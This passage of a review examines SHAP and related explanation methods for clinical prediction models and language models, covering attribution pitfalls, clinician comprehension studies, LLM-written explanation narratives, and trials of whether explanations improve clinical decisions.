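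Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, did look beyond the plausible words. Two pharmacists had labelled 3,695 progress notes from 66 patients at a Chinese hospital according to whether each mentioned a recognised reason to give drugs that prevent stress damage to the stomach lining. The best classifier was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and is not a language model. It used weighted counts of words and word pairs, and SHAP ranked these over the whole test set instead of colouring individual notes.

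Jiang and colleagues compared the top ten terms with the official guideline. "Anticoagulation" and "trauma" matched it directly, and most of the others, such as "bleeding" and "postoperative", matched it indirectly. The list also included "meniscus injury", a usually minor knee problem. They suspected it was there because of how the notes were written.

The pharmacists then reviewed all 39 test notes that the classifier got wrong. One described a brain scan with a suspected small haemorrhage. The classifier gave it a probability of 0.990, probably because of the word "bleeding", although the guideline item concerns a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. This example is debatable, because this kind of haemorrhage can count as a stroke, which is also on the guideline's list. Another note recorded an operation from 1 pm to 6 pm. The classifier gave it a probability of only 0.040, although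 surgery lasting more than three hours qualifies.

A model that only counts words and word pairs was bound to match keywords, so we can learn little about language models from this result. The study is more useful as an example of checking a SHAP ranking by having pharmacists read the model's errors. "Bleeding" looked like a success in the ranking, and the pharmacists found the problem only when they read the errors. They could not have found the missed operation from the ranking either, because the note did not include how long the surgery took.

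Plausible highlights don't have to come from the model that made the prediction. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) trained simple linear models to imitate a neural network that assigns billing codes to hospital discharge summaries, then took explanations from the linear models. An automatic measure of plausibility classed 65 of 99 of these explanations as informative, compared with 48 for the network's own attention weights. The imitation was good but imperfect, with the linear models' outputs correlating with the network's at 0.794. The study measured faithfulness and plausibility separately, which most of the later studies here did not, though its measure of faithfulness only compares outputs.

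### Negated findings

Clinical notes record many things the patient does not have, and a model can misuse this information in ways that a list of important words won't reveal. Thomas and colleagues found that negation predicted suicidal thoughts. But "I can't go on" and "I don't want to die" both contain a negation and mean nearly opposite things. In one of the conversations they invented, the person denies having any specific plan, and knowing that negation is important in general doesn't tell a counsellor how the classifier treats that sentence.

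Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested the use of negated findings directly. They didn't produce Shapley heat maps, but their method also runs the model on incomplete inputs:

1. Split a case into findings, such as "fever" or "no recent travel", and choose eight of them.
2. Show the model every subset of the eight, with the same multiple-choice list of diagnoses each time.
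3. Record how strongly the model prefers a diagnosis $d$ to its closest competitor, $v_d(T) = s_T(d) - \max_{c \neq d} s_T(c)$, where $s_T(c)$ is the log-probability of the letter for diagnosis $c$ when the model sees the findings in $T$.
4. Calculate the joint effect of each single finding, pair and set of three, in the same way as for the words of "no chest pain".
5. Flag joint effects that look clinically wrong, repeat the test with other wordings and orders, and ask medical reviewers to judge a sample.

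The analysis covered five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and 500 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of structured patient records. Single findings accounted for only 18% of the total strength of the large effects, and combinations of findings accounted for the rest. Most combinations were reasonable. For example, evidence for pneumonia should weaken the case for asthma.

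Five reviewers judged 130 strong effects without knowing which model they came from or how the program had labelled them. They considered 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects were among the 20 that the program had flagged as misuse of negated or absent findings. In some, "no recent travel" increased support for allergic sinusitis, an asthma flare-up or the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome. Liao and colleagues deliberately chose many suspicious effects for the sample, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often such errors occur.

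Scoring findings one at a time would have uncovered none of the 11 invalid effects, and scoring pairs would have uncovered 4. Scoring sets of up to three necessarily uncovers all 11, because the sample came from that search. These single-finding scores measure each finding on its own, so the result doesn't directly apply to Shapley values, which include a share of every combination's effect. But Shapley values would split a faulty three-way effect equally among the three findings, so two thirds of the error could fall on two legitimate symptoms.

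The way of removing a finding mattered here too. Hiding "no chest pain" doesn't tell the model that the patient has chest pain, but a model may still respond oddly to the gap. Liao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 cases with "not specified" in place of each hidden finding. The table shows the average number of suspicious effects per case:

| Model | Finding deleted | Finding marked "not specified" |
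|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.38 | 2.17 |
| MedGemma | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| Med42 | 1.38 | 0.87 |
| BioMistral | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Most of the apparent misuse disappeared for BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, so the deletion itself probably caused much of it. Nearly all of the apparent misuse remained for Qwen2.5.

Even when a model does misuse evidence, its diagnosis may not change. Editing the travel finding substantially changed the model's preferences in only 11.6% of cases where the finding had a large effect, and in 5.6% of cases where its effect was small. The edits almost never changed the ranking of the correct diagnosis. A family history that named the disease mattered more. When Liao and colleagues removed a mention of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disorder, from one patient's family history, Qwen2.5's preference for that diagnosis fell by 9.5 log-probability units, but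 the diagnosis still ranked first. In a similar test with BioMistral, a different diagnosis moved to the top.

The audit treats "no recent travel" as a single unit. A heat map could do the same, though someone would first have to identify the negated findings in the free text.

### Split words

Tokenizers often split medical terms and numbers. Delaunay gives the example of a blood pressure of "68/40", and scored whole words in his tests for this reason. A heat map from the dementia study would make no sense to a clinician. The fragment "ing" had the second-highest average SHAP value in favour of dementia, and different forms of a word received opposite signs. "Reach" and "dry" counted for dementia, while "reaching" and "drying" counted against it.

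Masayoshi and colleagues found that only JMedRoBERTa's tokenizer recognised medical terms properly. Two of the others often split a single Japanese character into several tokens, so a token-level heat map would have to give one character several colours. The models themselves may still work well with these fragments. After fine-tuning, the two models had correlations of 0.231 and 0.242 with the original priorities, not far below JMedRoBERTa's 0.254.

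The sum of a word's fragment values generally differs from the value the word would get as a single unit. In the triage example, the Shapley values of "chest" and "pain" add up to +0.283, while "chest pain" as one unit gets +0.375. It is better to choose whole words or phrases as the units before running the calculation.

Misspellings cause a related problem. In one of Thomas and colleagues' invented conversations, the writer misspells the German for "broke up", and the classifier gives the word little importance. They count this as robustness to typing errors, but elsewhere they conclude from the same conversation that the model doesn't fully capture misspelled language. A low attribution fits both readings. Rerunning the classifier with the spelling corrected would show which is right.

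### Template text and long notes

Every ultrasound request in Masayoshi and colleagues' study had the same three headings, for the department, the examination and its purpose. They warn that tokens shared by all requests may absorb importance and make the map misleading, and they adjusted their calculation to reduce this. This probably happens because the baseline removes the headings along with everything else, so the headings get credit for turning a meaningless input into something like an ordinary request. Keeping the headings in every coalition would avoid this, because the attributions would then explain the difference between a patient's request and a blank form.

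Some template text remained prominent even after the adjustment. In the aneurysm request, SHAP highlighted half of the Japanese word for "scrotum". The patient needed a scan of the neck arteries, and the word appeared only because the hospital uses the same appointment name for scans of the thyroid, the scrotum and other structures near the skin. The paper's English translation of the request omits this highlight, which makes the map look more sensible than the Japanese original.

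Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde instead ran SHAP on the whole input, including their template, and removed the template's tokens from the results afterwards. This makes the lists easier to read, but the remaining values no longer add up to the change in the model's output, and readers can't see how much of the prediction came from the template.

BERT models usually accept no more than 512 tokens, so Shu and colleagues cut longer notes into overlapping pieces and used the highest-scoring piece as the score for the whole visit. Separate maps of the pieces can then overstate a phrase's effect on that score. Suppose two pieces each mention "speech delay", and each scores 0.9 with the phrase and 0.1 without it. Separate maps would give each mention +0.8, or +1.6 in total, although both mentions together raise the visit's score by only 0.8. Shapley values for the whole note would give each mention +0.4.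 Splitting a note can also separate a finding from the heading that explains it, such as "family history".

Cutting off the end of a note is simpler but loses information. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the BERT model read at most 128 tokens of each note, while another neural network could read 512. This may be one reason BERT did worse. A heat map for that BERT model could not colour anything beyond the cut, even if the reason for the drug was in the last line.

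## Do clinicians understand Shapley explanations, and does prose help?

An accurate map can still mislead a doctor who doesn't know what its colours measure. Most researchers who have studied whether clinicians understand Shapley explanations showed them bar charts instead of coloured notes, with one bar for each patient measurement, such as age, heart rate or a blood result. The arithmetic is the same, but the bars are labelled and usually sorted by size, while the words in a note stay in their original order and people read each one in the context of the words around it. Good results with charts may therefore not apply to heat maps of text. In many of these studies, researchers also only asked clinicians whether they understood an explanation, and didn't test them.

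### Reading a chart and knowing what it measures

The most encouraging test involved a tool authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 "providers" (doctors and others who diagnose and treat patients) the tool's display of real patients' data, with and without SHAP values. Each clinician made eight assessments. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%), and all 30 preferred the display with them.

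The clinicians also reported in all 240 assessments that the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result, even in the five where they had misinterpreted the values. Although there were only five such cases, they show why a clinician's own report of understanding can't replace a test.

A clinician who knows which measurements raised the predicted risk and which lowered it can read such a display correctly. Knowing what the size of a SHAP value means is harder. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested both with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at UK universities. The participants read about invented patients whose risk of stomach or gullet cancer came from QCancer, an algorithm that uses details such as age, smoking and symptoms. Each risk had an explanation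 from either SHAP or Occlusion-1, a version of leave-one-out.

Most participants could find the most important factor, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students naming it correctly for at least three of their four patients. They then had to choose which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant. For SHAP, the estimated chance of a correct choice was about 32% for the public and 24% for the students, compared with 25% for guessing. For leave-one-out, it was 24% and 39%, and only the students did reliably better than guessing. These results were poor, since the correct answers closely followed explanatory text that participants had just seen.

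The test may have been a little too strict in grading answers about SHAP. One of the answers it counted as wrong was "The portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". This is roughly right because, by the efficiency property, SHAP values divide the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline patient's risk among the features. Someone who chose that answer might have understood SHAP well enough for many purposes.

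They could still have made a mistake with "no chest pain", where deleting a red word raises the score. To avoid it, a doctor has to know that a word's Shapley value is an average over incomplete versions of the note. Most participants in Rago and colleagues' study did not recognise this.

### What clinicians say they prefer

When researchers ask about preference, SHAP charts usually do well. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and another hospital specialist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to predict when heart failure is about to worsen. For a single patient, they showed three explanations:

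- a SHAP bar chart;
- a table of counterfactuals, which are changes to the laboratory values that would change the prediction;
- an "anchor", a rule stating that two of the values were enough to put the patient in the high-risk group.

Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked being able to take in the bars and colours quickly, and some said they had no time to read through numbers.

The ranking partly reflects problems with the alternatives. Six participants misread the counterfactual table as a series of measurements over time, and one cardiologist pointed out that a sodium level in it would be "incompatible with life". Ten participants thought the anchor was too simple or told them nothing new. Each method also had its own format, so the interviews can't show whether participants preferred Shapley values or just the chart.

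The interviews also don't show that participants understood SHAP. Seven were confused about some aspect of it, such as what the values meant, and one cardiologist said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. The interviewers resolved the initial confusion with a short explanation but didn't test anyone afterwards. Ten participants said the chart matched their own clinical judgement, which is a sign of plausibility. Nine also thought they could learn something about the prediction's accuracy from it. But SHAP values add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong, so a clinician can use the chart to find an error only by noticing that a factor makes no sense.

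In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) compared explanations across more patients. Their models came from ALFABETO, an Italian project that uses medical history, blood tests and numerical features from chest X-rays to predict whether a COVID-19 patient needs to stay in hospital. Five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors each assessed 10 patients. For each patient, they saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree built to imitate the model near that case, and a Bayesian network, a separate model of how the variables depend on one another.

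The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation for 72% of their cases. The emergency doctors chose it for 44% and the decision tree for 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors already use. Two clinicians thought aloud while they worked, and both averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. But preferences seem quite personal. A pair of clinicians judged each patient's explanations, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about how understandable or useful the explanations were.

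Half of the predictions in this study differed from what doctors had decided for the patient during the pandemic, and so counted as wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions, so even if they accepted every correct one, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so this doesn't show that SHAP caused the agreement, and many of the wrong predictions may have concerned borderline patients. But clinicians who rated the SHAP charts as easy to understand didn't use them to catch most of the errors.

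A chart is also of little use to a clinician who doesn't know the features on it. In another set of interviews, published in 2025, 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany looked at a SHAP list for an imaginary patient, from a planned tool for early detection of cachexia, a wasting of muscle and fat that can accompany lung cancer. The features were measurements of muscles, organs and fat taken from scans. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with these features, but several knew little more than the names. Ten said they couldn't use the list to judge whether the tool was right. The only two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who interpret such scans but don't usually meet the patients. The oncologists and other doctors who would have to explain the result to a patient couldn't use the list.

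A heat map of a clinical note mostly avoids this problem, since its features are words that clinicians use every day. But this familiarity may lead a doctor who sees red on "chest pain" to assume that the meaning is obvious, when the same doctor would realize that "torso fat" on a chart needs explaining.

#### When two explanations conflict

Different methods can highlight different words or measurements for the same prediction, as SHAP and integrated gradients did on medical abstracts. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how much such disagreement would bother them. The clinicians saw explanations for two patients whom an algorithm had correctly identified as likely to deteriorate within hours. For each patient, two methods each listed three main factors, drawn from vital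 signs and other patient data. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, which the second method left out. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The clinicians weren't very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. Most of them would treat an alert as a reason to go and examine the patient, and six said they valued an accurate prediction above an accurate explanation. This makes sense for an alarm, because two conflicting lists do little harm if a nurse goes to the same bedside either way.

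This is less reassuring when clinicians need the explanation to help them decide whether to believe the model. Every alert in these interviews was correct, but clinicians on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is correct. One neonatal doctor favoured one of the two explanations because it fitted what the doctor already believed about the patient. If clinicians choose between conflicting explanations this way, they will tend to pick the more plausible one, which may not be the more faithful.

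These studies all used patient data in tables. Evidence about Shapley explanations of language model prompts comes from outside medicine. FeatureSHAP is a tool that divides credit among the parts of a prompt for programming tasks. Its developers surveyed 37 software practitioners, who said the explanations helped them interpret the model's output. This is only weak evidence for how heat maps would work in a clinic, because programmers can often check the output by running the code, and doctors can't check a diagnosis that way.

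### Does the format matter more than the method?

Clinicians in the cardiology interviews wanted charts, but Rago and colleagues expected that a simple sentence might work better. Leave-one-out is easy to put into words. For a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, QCancer estimated a risk of 31.9%. According to the text explanation, difficulty swallowing raised the risk by 30.8 percentage points compared with not having that symptom, age raised it by 28.7 points compared with being 40, and indigestion raised it by 22.1 points.

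Each sentence describes one change that somebody could enter into QCancer and check. But the changes can't be added together, because the rises attributed to this patient's six factors sum to 108 percentage points, while the patient's total risk is only 32%. Leave-one-out breaks efficiency in the chest-pain example for the same reason. SHAP values would add up correctly, but Rago and colleagues couldn't find a natural sentence for them and tested SHAP only as a chart.

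Each participant compared the SHAP chart with a leave-one-out explanation. Half saw leave-one-out as a chart and half saw it as text. They rated their own understanding from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the second explanation in each pair scored than the first, and a dagger marks statistically significant differences.

| Comparison | What changes | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
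| SHAP chart, then leave-one-out chart | Method | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| Leave-one-out chart, then leave-one-out text | Format | +1.06† | −0.09 |
| SHAP chart, then leave-one-out text | Both | +0.80† | +0.67† |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. The public's ratings fit this well, since changing the method while keeping the chart made almost no difference, but changing the chart to text made a large one. The conclusion doesn't hold for the students, who rated text no higher than a chart of the same numbers. If anything, the method mattered more to them, though that difference could be due to chance.

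The results for trust are also mixed. The public trusted leave-one-out text more than the SHAP chart, by 0.46 points. The students trusted the leave-one-out chart more than the SHAP chart, by 0.57 points, with no clear difference between SHAP and text. The wording around the charts may have contributed. A note above each SHAP chart described its percentages as "an indicative importance only", while the note for leave-one-out plainly stated what would happen to the risk if a value changed. That difference alone could reasonably lead a reader to trust the SHAP chart less.

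This experiment included medical students but no doctors, so it gives little reason to think replacing a chart with text will help doctors. It also provides no evidence that either format improves real understanding, since most participants couldn't say what the percentages meant.

### Having a language model write the explanation

The leave-one-out sentences came from a fixed template, so they could contain only the factor, the number and the comparison. Several newer systems instead give SHAP scores to a language model and ask it to write an explanation for clinicians. The result reads more naturally, but the language model also receives other information and has its own medical knowledge, so it can add reasons that the SHAP scores don't contain.

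Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, built such a system for a model that predicts whether a patient with a mental health condition will return to the emergency department within 30 days. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built one for models that predict whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, worked with a model that detects cognitive impairment from up to 30 seconds of speech. Only their system uses SHAP scores for words.

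| System | What SHAP scored | What else entered the prompt | Who or what rated the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Variables from patient records | Averages for all patients, risk thresholds, the patient's details | A medical student and a graduate student |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Measurements, drugs and coded diagnoses | Thresholds from the literature, medical terminology, clinical notes | Another language model |
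| Haghbin and colleagues | Words in a transcript | The transcript, the prediction, measures of language and speech | Two primary care physicians |

#### Checking the prose against the scores

Ahmed and colleagues kept closest to the SHAP scores. Their prompt ranks the factors by SHAP value and adds population figures for comparison, so the language model can write, for example, that a patient's four visits in two months are well above the average of 1.03. Two students independently compared 100 randomly chosen narratives with the patient records, the population figures and the SHAP rankings. They also looked for invented facts and checked whether each factor pushed the risk in the stated direction. They found one error, a figure of 92 that should have been 93.

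The check is sensible because it tests whether the prose matches the scores as well as whether it sounds right. The near-perfect result is a little surprising, though, because a language model had also sorted free-text entries into some of the variables, and it was right only 63% of the time for the patient's home environment. A narrative that relied on a wrong entry should have failed the comparison with the original record, unless the 100 narratives seldom mentioned the home environment.

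Prose can mislead even when it matches the scores. Exercise habits were "unclear" for 60% of visits, yet the SHAP plot showed such categories as influential. Ahmed and colleagues warn that these scores probably reflect what staff failed to write down, not anything about the patient. A bar labelled "Exercise: unclear" at least looks odd, whereas a fluent sentence about the patient's uncertain exercise habits would hide the problem. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test how the narratives affect clinicians' trust or decisions.

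#### A higher score from another language model

In NEURON, ordinary code writes the sections that list the SHAP factors and the patient's values, so the language model cannot alter them. The language model then writes an overall interpretation that also draws on clinical notes and general medical knowledge. The prompt includes an instruction not to mention SHAP.

In one example, the interpretation explains that high blood urea suggests "cardiorenal syndrome", in which heart and kidney problems make each other worse, and that low urine output suggests poor blood flow to the kidneys. It attributes low blood oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs, and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys and more help with breathing. SHAP values could show that urea, urine output and oxygen raised the predicted risk of death, but not that the prediction model had recognised any of these conditions or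 that treating the kidneys would lower the risk. These may be good clinical suggestions, but they come from the language model and its other sources, and a doctor could easily mistake them for the prediction model's reasons.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report an overall "human-aligned" score of 0.807 for the narratives, compared with 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP output. No human gave these ratings. One language model wrote the narratives and another, gpt-oss:20b, judged them. The overall score is the average of four ratings:

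| Rating by the language model | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in how sensible and useful the text seems, and more than half of that improvement comes from the last row. The faithfulness ratings are practically equal, and they reflect only whether the text matched the information given to the judge, not what the prediction model did. The 30 runs behind each average regenerated explanations from the same patient data, so they don't show how the narratives would vary between patients.

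Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model still sometimes added outside information despite explicit rules against it. In some runs, a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the patient was receiving neither. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But it could also produce more convincing reasons that the prediction model never used. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to test the system with clinicians next.

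#### From words to symptoms

Haghbin and colleagues' system works in four stages, all using the same Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters:

1. The language model receives each word's SHAP score, the transcript and the predicted diagnosis. It links the important words to six aspects of language and thinking, such as richness of vocabulary or difficulty with spatial reasoning.
2. It interprets separate measurements of the speech, such as how often words repeat and how long the pauses are.
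3. It combines the two interpretations.
4. It picks the four most telling aspects and writes a short report.

For a healthy speaker, the report cited words such as "curtains" and "apron" as evidence of a rich vocabulary. For a speaker with Alzheimer's disease, it treated the highlighted word "something" as a sign of difficulty finding words. Both interpretations are reasonable, but neither is in the SHAP scores. The score for "curtains" shows only that the word pushed the model towards its prediction. The model may have learned that healthy people in its training data mentioned curtains more often, without representing vocabulary richness at all.

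The measurements in the second stage create a bigger gap because a program calculates them separately from the prediction model. A report can therefore cite long pauses as evidence of impairment even if the model didn't use them. The model also uses the sound of the voice and the speaker's age group, which the word scores don't cover, so the report would attribute a prediction to the speaker's words even if the sound of the voice determined it.

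Two primary care physicians reviewed 70 reports without seeing the predictions or diagnoses, and found that they closely matched the patients' language. The physicians agreed with each other on 98% of cases. Five other clinicians tried the system and gave it 82 out of 100 for usability. These results are good evidence that the reports describe patients sensibly and that clinicians find the system easy to use, but the physicians had no way to check whether the reports describe the model.

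All 70 reports also came from cases that the model had predicted correctly. The language model is given the prediction before it writes, so it might produce an equally persuasive report for a wrong prediction, which is when a doctor most needs a warning. Reviewing reports on wrong predictions would test this. Shuffling the SHAP scores among the words and generating the report again would be another useful check. If the report hardly changed, the language model would be basing it on the transcript and the diagnosis, not the scores.

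#### Prose for "no chest pain"

A language model explaining the triage note's score could easily add a reason that the Shapley values don't provide. Given the note, the probability of 0.15 and the three Shapley values, it might well write, "The patient denies chest pain, which makes a cardiac cause less likely." Few doctors would object to the medical reasoning, but the sentence doesn't say what the note is being compared with. The note scores far below "chest pain" but slightly above a blank note. The sentence also implies that the scoring model connected "no" with "chest pain". Model B reacts to "no" anywhere in a note, yet it has the same Shapley values, so the language model would write the same sentence about it.

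A template in the style of Rago and colleagues' leave-one-out text would be duller but safer. It could show that deleting "no" raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.80, and that deleting "chest" or "pain" raises it to 0.20. A program can fill in these numbers with three extra runs of the model, and a doctor can check each one. The template would also correct the mistaken impression that the red words are keeping the score up, but it still wouldn't distinguish Model A from Model B.

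## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions or mislead them?

Clinicians can like an explanation, read it correctly and still make a worse decision because of it. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with the correct answers. No published experiment seems to have done this with Shapley heat maps of clinical notes. The closest evidence comes from studies of charts of patient data, heat maps of images, written explanations and highlighted sentences.

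These experiments measure different outcomes. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Acceptance is a behaviour, measured by how far clinicians move towards the model's advice. Accuracy is how close their decisions come to the truth, and over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong. An explanation can raise trust and acceptance while leaving accuracy unchanged or lowering it.

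### Weight of advice

A common measure of acceptance is the weight of advice. A clinician makes a first estimate $e_1$, sees the model's advice $a$, and then gives a second estimate $e_2$:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{e_1 - a}$$

A value of 0 means the clinician kept the first estimate, 1 means the clinician fully adopted the advice, and a negative value means the clinician moved away from it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave that case out.

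Suppose a sonographer judges from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 26 weeks old, sees the model's estimate of 30 weeks, and settles on 29. The weight of advice is (26 − 29)/(26 − 30), or 0.75. It is the same whether the true age is 31 weeks, in which case the change cut the error from five weeks to two, or 25 weeks, in which case the change raised the error from one week to four.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore add a measure that takes the truth into account. They count clinicians as over-relying on the model when they move towards an estimate that is further from the truth than their own, and as under-relying when they fail to move towards one that is closer. Everything else is appropriate reliance. The sonographer's change is appropriate if the fetus is 31 weeks old and over-reliance if it is 25 weeks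 old.

### Do explanations make clinicians accept more advice?

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested acceptance with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of ordering blood products before operations. They decided what to order for invented patients, saw a model's advice, and decided again. Each clinician worked through six cases with the model's result only, six with the result and a SHAP chart of the patient's data, and six with the result, the chart and a written clinical interpretation. The order of the three formats varied between clinicians. The table shows the average weight of advice in several groups:

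| Group | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

When shown only the result, the senior doctors on the faculty moved about a third of the way towards the advice. When also shown SHAP and a clinical interpretation, they moved nearly three quarters of the way, as far as the residents did. The SHAP chart accounted for more than half of the faculty's increase but only about a third of the residents'. This difference may be due to chance, because the reported averages imply only 11 faculty members.

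A rise from 0.34 to 0.73 means better orders if the model recommended the right amount of blood, but unnecessary transfusions if it recommended too much. The researchers measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the orders were better. They present their findings as a guide to best practice, but that would require evidence that the final decisions improved.

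Clinicians also never saw the written interpretation without the SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether the chart contributed anything beyond the text.

The surgeons' results show why trust and acceptance need separate measures. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose clearly, from 25.1 with the result only to 30.9 with the full explanation. Their weight of advice, which measures how much they followed the system, rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance.

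Earlier research focused on trust and had mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024), a systematic review, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase and three found no effect. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. The reviewers searched in March 2023, before explanations written by language models had become common, and classified the studies by whether the model used images or tables.

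### Do explanations make decisions more accurate?

Nicolson and colleagues measured trust, reliance and accuracy in the same experiment. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They first judged 65 images alone. At least a day later they repeated the task with the model's estimate, and after another break with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation, which was not based on Shapley values, used heat maps to match parts of the image with similar parts of images from the model's training data.

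| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The estimate alone clearly improved accuracy. Adding explanations improved it slightly more, but this gain was not statistically significant, and neither were the changes in weight of advice and appropriate reliance. Only confidence rose significantly when the clinicians received explanations, and trust, if anything, fell a little.

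The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. With explanations, one clinician's error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. Four of the ten did worse. One of those four reported that, because of the explanations, they lost interest in the model's estimates and stopped looking at them. The clinician whose error rose most found it interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer.

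Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, with a correlation of −0.74 between their rating and the change in their error. This is more encouraging than most evidence about self-reports, but a hospital could use the ratings only after its clinicians had tried the explanations. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. Some of the individual changes may also be due to practice or chance, since there were only ten clinicians and the explanations always came in the last session.

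Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance in this experiment. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. In the last session, they under-relied on it about twice as often as they over-relied on it. This is partly because the task was unusual. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, and none of the clinicians had trained to judge age by eye.

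Explanations have little chance to prevent harm when the model is good. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger trial, published in 2023, that included deliberately biased models. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who assessed X-ray cases of patients with respiratory failure. Half of them saw image-based explanations along with the model's ratings. The clinicians were more accurate with ordinary models and less accurate with biased ones, and the explanations did not prevent this loss of accuracy.

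### Right and wrong advice about skin images

The average effect of an explanation can hide a benefit when the model is right and a harm when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separated the two in experiments that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They compared four kinds of assistance:

- the model's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation;
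- the prediction with a heat map from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight regions of an image;
- the prediction with similar images that have the same diagnosis;
- the prediction with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

#### Lay people

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about exactly ten of them. Assistance raised their overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of assistance added or took away:

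| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Heat maps had almost the same effect as the prediction alone. The lead of written explanations in the last column depends on how often the AI was right. If it had been right about only half of the images, and each kind of advice had kept the same effect, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and heat maps by 2.9.

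The written explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, even low-rated written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heat map did. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This asymmetry was real and is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation seemed reasonable.

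A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for whatever the classifier had predicted. Like the reports that language models write from SHAP scores, these justifications could therefore make medical sense without describing the model that made the prediction.

#### Primary care physicians

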